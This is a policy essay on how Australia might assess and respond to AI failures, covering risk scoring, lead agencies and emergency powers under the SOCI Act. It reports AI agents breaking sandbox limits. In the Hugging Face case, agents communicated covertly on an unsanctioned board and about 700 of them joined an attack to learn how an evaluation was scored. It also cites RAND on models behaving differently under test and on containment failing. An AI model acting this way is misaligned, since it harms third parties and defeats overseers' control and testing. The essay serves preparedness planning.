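Suppose Australian banks let AI agents approve payments and block suspected fraud, and most of these agents run on the same model. A faulty update makes them reject legitimate payments. The numbers below are invented.

In the reasonable worst case, a third of the country can't pay by card or bank transfer for four days. Officials leave out the extreme version, in which the agents also corrupt every bank's records and backups. The five-year horizon applies because nobody intends the harm.

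Officials estimate the likelihood by splitting it into three parts. They assign a 50 per cent chance that one model comes to handle enough payments, a 20 per cent chance that it then develops a serious fault, and a 20 per cent chance that the banks' fallback systems fail for days. Multiplying these gives 2 per cent, which falls in the 1 to 5 per cent band.

Officials expect 15 deaths, mostly among people who couldn't buy medicine, and A$3 billion in losses. On the Australian study's scale, the deaths are only moderate but the losses are severe, one step below catastrophic. The impact score is based on the worse of the two, so it is 4. Officials mark their confidence as low and name an owner for the risk, perhaps the central bank. In the public version, they describe the disruption and tell shops to keep some cash, without revealing which fallback system is weakest.

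No such failure has ever happened, so the 2 per cent has no base rate behind it, but parts of it can be estimated from data. Banks know how often software updates go wrong and how long their outages last, and they could measure the fallback figure by switching the agents off one Sunday morning. The guesswork is mostly about how the agents behave. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but the testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would do this in a bank. Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses would gradually supply that number.

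Experts would also disagree about the inputs. If their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent for the first, 5 to 50 for the second and 10 to 50 for the third, the result could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 per cent, a range that includes parts of four of the five bands. Surveys alone don't settle this, partly because they define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Queensland survey paper, ranked finance among the most vulnerable sectors, but its examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses, far above the Australian threshold.

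Officials should publish the full range of expert estimates and check whether the disagreement affects any decision. For example, if better fallback systems cost A$10 million and halved the losses, they would pay for themselves at any chance of failure above about 0.7 per cent. Experts who put the chance at 1 per cent and 20 per cent could therefore support the same spending, and only those with estimates below the threshold would have a reason to object. Officials could then focus on whether the chance is above that threshold.

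The last difficulty is that AI can change faster than the assessments are updated. In three years, payment agents could go from a trial at one bank to handling most of the country's transactions, which would leave the score badly out of date. The American ten-year cycle is much worse, with the next report not due until December 2033. Britain's last two editions came 18 months apart, which is better but still slow for AI.

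Rescoring a single entry when something important changes would be better than redoing the whole assessment every few months, which would exhaust everyone involved. Such changes could include one model handling more than a set share of payments, a new model showing a dangerous ability in tests, or a serious incident abroad. Clause 60A allows at most three years between assessments and lets the rules prescribe further procedures, so the Australian government could add these triggers without amending the Act again.

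## Lead agencies, preparedness and crisis response

A government preparing for an AI failure has to decide who is responsible for the preparation and what they may order companies to do if it happens. Sepasspour has written under his own name about who should be responsible, while the detailed proposals on emergency powers are from Global Shield Australia.

### Who should own the risk?

In a Canberra Times opinion piece, Arnagretta Hunter and Sepasspour argue that "the government must take the lead" before the next crisis hits. They also want Parliament to put the process for assessing national risks into law, so that governments keep repeating it. Hunter is a physician and a fellow at the Australian National University, where Sepasspour has been a visiting fellow.

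Recent Australian history strengthens their case for legislation. As industry minister, Ed Husic led two and a half years of consultation on a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, says the proposal "evaporated" when Tim Ayres replaced Husic in May 2025.

If government takes the lead, it still has to decide which department should do the work. All-hazards policy suggests using a central coordinator, since an agency responsible for one hazard has little reason to write plans that also serve the others. This is an inference from Sepasspour's general argument, and it would still allow a specialist AI agency to work under the coordinator.

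The main argument for a specialist agency is expertise. Suppose a developer reports that its new model has copied itself onto a server outside the company. Someone in government has to judge within hours whether the report is credible, whether other copies are running and what would stop them. Staff at an agency that tests models all year might be able to do that, unlike an emergency manager who has spent twenty years on bushfires. They would also already know whom to call at the developer.

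But the same agency would have no authority over hospitals or ports. Once an AI failure reaches them, most of the work is ordinary emergency management, such as moving patients and finding generators. A central coordinator handles this work much better than the agency would.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2021), a former research centre at Oxford, proposed a structure for managing extreme risks in Britain that could combine a specialist agency with a central office. It borrowed the "three lines of defence" from finance, where business units are responsible for the risks they take, a central risk office checks them, and auditors check both. For AI, the specialist agency would be responsible for the risk and the central office would challenge its plans. A crisis also needs one person in charge, so the plan would have to specify when command passes from one body to the other. One sensible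 rule is that the AI agency leads while the problem stays inside a developer's systems, and the central coordinator takes over once other services start to fail.

Australia has some of the relevant bodies but no obvious lead agency. According to the law firm Corrs in *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future*, the Office of AI, in the Prime Minister's department, coordinates the design of national AI standards. The AI Safety Institute has begun testing frontier models. The Attorney-General's Department lists further safety priorities under different ministers. An assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio is responsible for consumer law, and the Attorney-General is responsible for automated government decisions. Dividing responsibility this way is reasonable for writing rules but would work poorly in an emergency.

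### The British Cabinet committee

Britain is trying coordination led by the prime minister. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The announcement came with *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which the Prime Minister's Office calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

A prime minister can settle an argument between two departments in one meeting, which no AI agency could do. The committee will still need technical advice, and the obvious source is the AI Security Institute (AISI). For now, the institute's advice seems to reach politicians quickly. On 29 November, Burnham received its letter warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and he read parts of it to MPs the next day. The MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

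Burnham also told the MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry a week earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such an attack concerns the ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI, and a committee could decide in advance which of them leads the response.

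British prime ministers create and abolish Cabinet committees as they please, so the next prime minister could drop this one more easily than the kind of legal duty Hunter and Sepasspour want. The committee is also less than a week old, so it is too early to tell whether it will run exercises or mostly discuss policy.

### How the last-resort powers work

Whoever leads needs a way to make companies act. In Australia, the strongest is Part 3A of the SOCI Act. Global Shield Australia summarises it in its August 2025 submission on cyber strategy, and the process runs roughly as follows:

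1. A serious incident affects critical infrastructure, or is likely to. It must also create a material risk of seriously harming Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. Ransomware at one suburban clinic wouldn't qualify, but an attack that blacked out Melbourne probably would.
2. The Minister for Home Affairs decides whether to use the powers.
3. The minister can have officials demand information from the companies involved and direct them to act. A direction might require a power company to disconnect a compromised control system.
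4. In a serious cyber incident, the minister can also have the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, intervene. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree to this.

Since the 2024 extension to all hazards, the minister can also use some of these powers in a natural disaster or a supply chain failure. The Signals Directorate can still intervene only in cyber incidents. The extension is useful for AI because many AI failures involve no intruder. If a bad update made banks' payment agents reject the banks' own customers, the minister could now direct the banks to switch the agents off without first establishing that there had been an attack.

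Two other parts of the Act apply earlier. Part 3 lets the minister order certain companies to take or stop an action when there is a risk to security. Part 2A lets the government order a company to fix serious deficiencies in its risk management program.

### Three steps to make them usable

In its December 2025 submission, Global Shield Australia welcomes the wider powers but calls them untested. A crisis serious enough to need them would move fast, and the states and the financial, health and telecommunications regulators would all be trying to act at once. Officials could spend the first day arguing about who has the authority to give which orders.

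Companies have complained for years that they don't know how the powers would work. Global Shield Australia quotes the Water Services Association of Australia asking in 2020, when the powers were still a proposal, what would trigger them and what role a company would have. In August 2025 the security firm Exabeam still found the thresholds unclear, and the Australian Banking Association wanted to know who in government would contact its members and in what order.

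Global Shield Australia's first proposed step is an operational framework describing the signs that might lead the government to consider using the powers, who makes each decision, and how the powers fit with those of other regulators. The framework would also explain companies' rights to compensation, the limits on what government may do with their information, and how officials hand back control afterwards. The second step is regular exercises with companies, states and federal agencies, including scenarios in which several disasters happen together. The third is published guidance with examples, with sensitive details kept in a classified version.

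None of these measures needs a new law, so the Department of Home Affairs could begin immediately. The exercises look most valuable because they are cheap and would expose mistakes in the other two measures. For example, a two-hour rehearsal could reveal that a bank can't switch off its payment agents without also disabling its fraud checks.

In its August submission, Global Shield Australia goes further and asks the government to plan for using its powers before an incident as well as during one, particularly for "fast-moving threats such as those associated with AI failures or misuse". It also asks for a review of the legal powers held by federal, state and local governments, and for better links between the national cyber response plan and the plans for wider catastrophes.

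It also argues that frank guidance would encourage companies to improve their own security, so that the government never has to step in. This may be true of a few large operators, but most companies will reasonably expect never to face a last-resort order, so the effect is probably small.

### What other AI emergency plans add

The three steps would prepare Australia for many hazards, but they include little about how officials would recognise an AI emergency, a problem other researchers have worked on. Proposals for the American government in 2024 included regular drills, agreed red lines and a clearer division of duties between agencies. That year RAND marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI, but in 2025 another RAND team produced a 61-page document on how to respond to one kind of AI incident.

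The newer RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and developers don't agree on which warning signs matter. Detection depends largely on developers testing their own models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with few outside checks. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control, standard tests, tracking of computing power, and protected channels for employees to raise an alarm. Global Shield Australia's framework would need similar measures, because a list of threat indicators only helps if someone is looking for them.

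*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce in advance which dangerous abilities they test for, what result would count as an emergency, and which security measures they would then apply. They would repeat the tests at set intervals. Setting thresholds in advance is a good way to avoid arguing about them during a crisis, but it relies on developers choosing strict thresholds for themselves.

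China has gone furthest in setting severity levels for AI incidents. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks, and national guidelines set severity levels and a four-phase response, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). Junior officials can use such levels to decide when an incident is urgent enough to alert a minister. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

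A threshold based on confirmed harm would often be met too late. If someone steals a model that can help make a pathogen, the harm might appear months later and in another country. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers must cover patterns of incidents as well as single events, and that a trigger works only if the people applying it can get the necessary data. The Australian powers cover incidents that are only likely, so the lack of information is a bigger obstacle here than the wording of the Act.

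*China has an AI crisis plan* has the most practical list of shutdown options. Depending on the incident, a government might want a developer to restrict access to a model, change its settings, or pause the service and return to an older version. Officials might also isolate affected systems or work with the companies that supply the computing power. The article recommends that Australia decide in advance who can authorise each step and understand what else would stop working, since switching off a model used by half the country's hospitals could also kill people.

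Somani and colleagues are less confident that a shutdown would work. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, but warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Detecting such a system an hour sooner could therefore help more than having another power to give orders.

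Contact between states is the least developed part of all these plans. The article in The Strategist recommends that Australia's defence and foreign affairs departments set up lines of communication for AI incidents, especially with the United States. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign policy institute, thinks AI coordination between the great powers is nearly impossible at present and wants states to prepare for a crisis that might change that. In the meantime, it sees value in existing technical networks, where experts from different countries know one another and meet regularly. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of AI risks and incidents. That would help, but it would only be a start, since "reporting is not response", as The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, puts it.

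### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

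How would Australia's arrangements, with the proposed improvements, have handled this? The exercise that follows is the author's analysis, not Global Shield Australia's.

OpenAI or Hugging Face would have known first. Neither appears to own Australian critical infrastructure, so the SOCI Act would not have required either company to tell the Australian government. The government would probably have heard from American officials, its AI Safety Institute's contacts or the news.

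Global Shield Australia's proposed reporting duty might not have helped, because it wouldn't cover an experimental model that Australia doesn't yet rely on. It would also require a report when someone's AI system "is used to cause serious harm", which awkwardly describes agents that attacked a company without being told to. Adding "or causes" would fix the wording.

The break-in was a cyber incident, so under Australia's crisis framework the cyber security minister would lead and Home Affairs would coordinate. These arrangements fit this case fairly well. *China has an AI crisis plan* argues that cyber arrangements fit AI incidents badly, because a model that coaches someone in making a weapon hasn't breached any computer system. That is right about weapons, but this incident did involve a breach. The responders would still need AI specialists, since stopping 700 cooperating agents may require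 quite different methods from expelling a criminal gang.

The last-resort powers would almost certainly not have applied, because a break-in at a foreign website doesn't seriously threaten Australia's stability. If the agents had also tampered with a model that Australian hospitals download from the platform, the minister could have demanded to know which hospitals had installed it and directed them to disconnect it. The Signals Directorate could also have helped if the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister agreed. With practice, officials might have done all of this in a day.

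Australian authorities couldn't have stopped the agents, because the developer and the computers were abroad, where a direction from Canberra would have had little practical force. Australia would have had to ask the US government or OpenAI for help. The US government might not have known much more, because according to The Future Society, no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

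The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, argues that Australia hasn't reckoned with its dependence on America for frontier AI, and that Australia has assets to bargain with. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, suggests that hosting AI infrastructure would give the Australian government some influence over global AI safety. Australia could use that influence to get each major developer to promise that Australian officials can phone at any hour and reach someone with the authority to stop a model.

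The result would be better if the agents had been running in Sydney. Global Shield Australia's amendment would bring the data centre under the Act, and its owner could cut the power. But owners usually can't see what a customer's agents are doing, so someone else would have to raise the alarm. An attack on a foreign company might still not meet the Part 3A test. The minister would then have to rely on a Part 3 direction, which requires a risk to security and may involve an assessment by the domestic intelligence agency. The government should find out in advance how long this process takes.

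### Could the powers go too far?

A democracy takes a serious step when it lets a minister give orders to private companies and gives an intelligence agency access to their systems. A government could exaggerate a threat, or act in good faith on bad advice. AI makes acting on bad advice more likely, because experts may honestly disagree about whether a strange result means danger.

Global Shield Australia's proposals would reduce this risk somewhat. Published criteria would leave a minister less room to improvise, and a company that knows its rights could object more quickly. Requiring two more ministers to approve an intervention would also help, though all three belong to the same government.

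The danger is greatest when the government acts early, before everyone can see that there is an emergency. If the minister orders a company to shut down a model because it might attack the power grid, the evidence may be secret and nobody will ever learn whether the attack would have happened. Global Shield Australia recognises that early use is complex and politically sensitive, and asks for clear thresholds. It would be sensible to add a quick review by someone outside the government, and to make early orders expire after a few days unless the minister can justify them again.

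Refusing to plan is no safer, because the powers are already law. A minister who has never rehearsed using them is more likely to order too much or give the order to the wrong company.

### Does a response plan give false comfort?

Having a plan could also make governments feel safe enough to allow things they should have stopped. In its letter to Burnham, AISI said current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

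Governments should be clear about what a response plan can do, because response helps most before an AI system has gained resources that its operators can't take back. That period could last weeks or end before a response begins. Neither RAND's work nor Global Shield Australia's includes an estimate of its length, and nobody knows enough to make one.

Exercises could reduce false comfort about preparedness. Most are designed so that participants succeed if they follow the plan. In at least one AI exercise, the shutdown order should fail, with the model already running on computers that nobody can locate. If the ministers taking part have no good options left, they should ask whether the developer should have been allowed to train the model at all.
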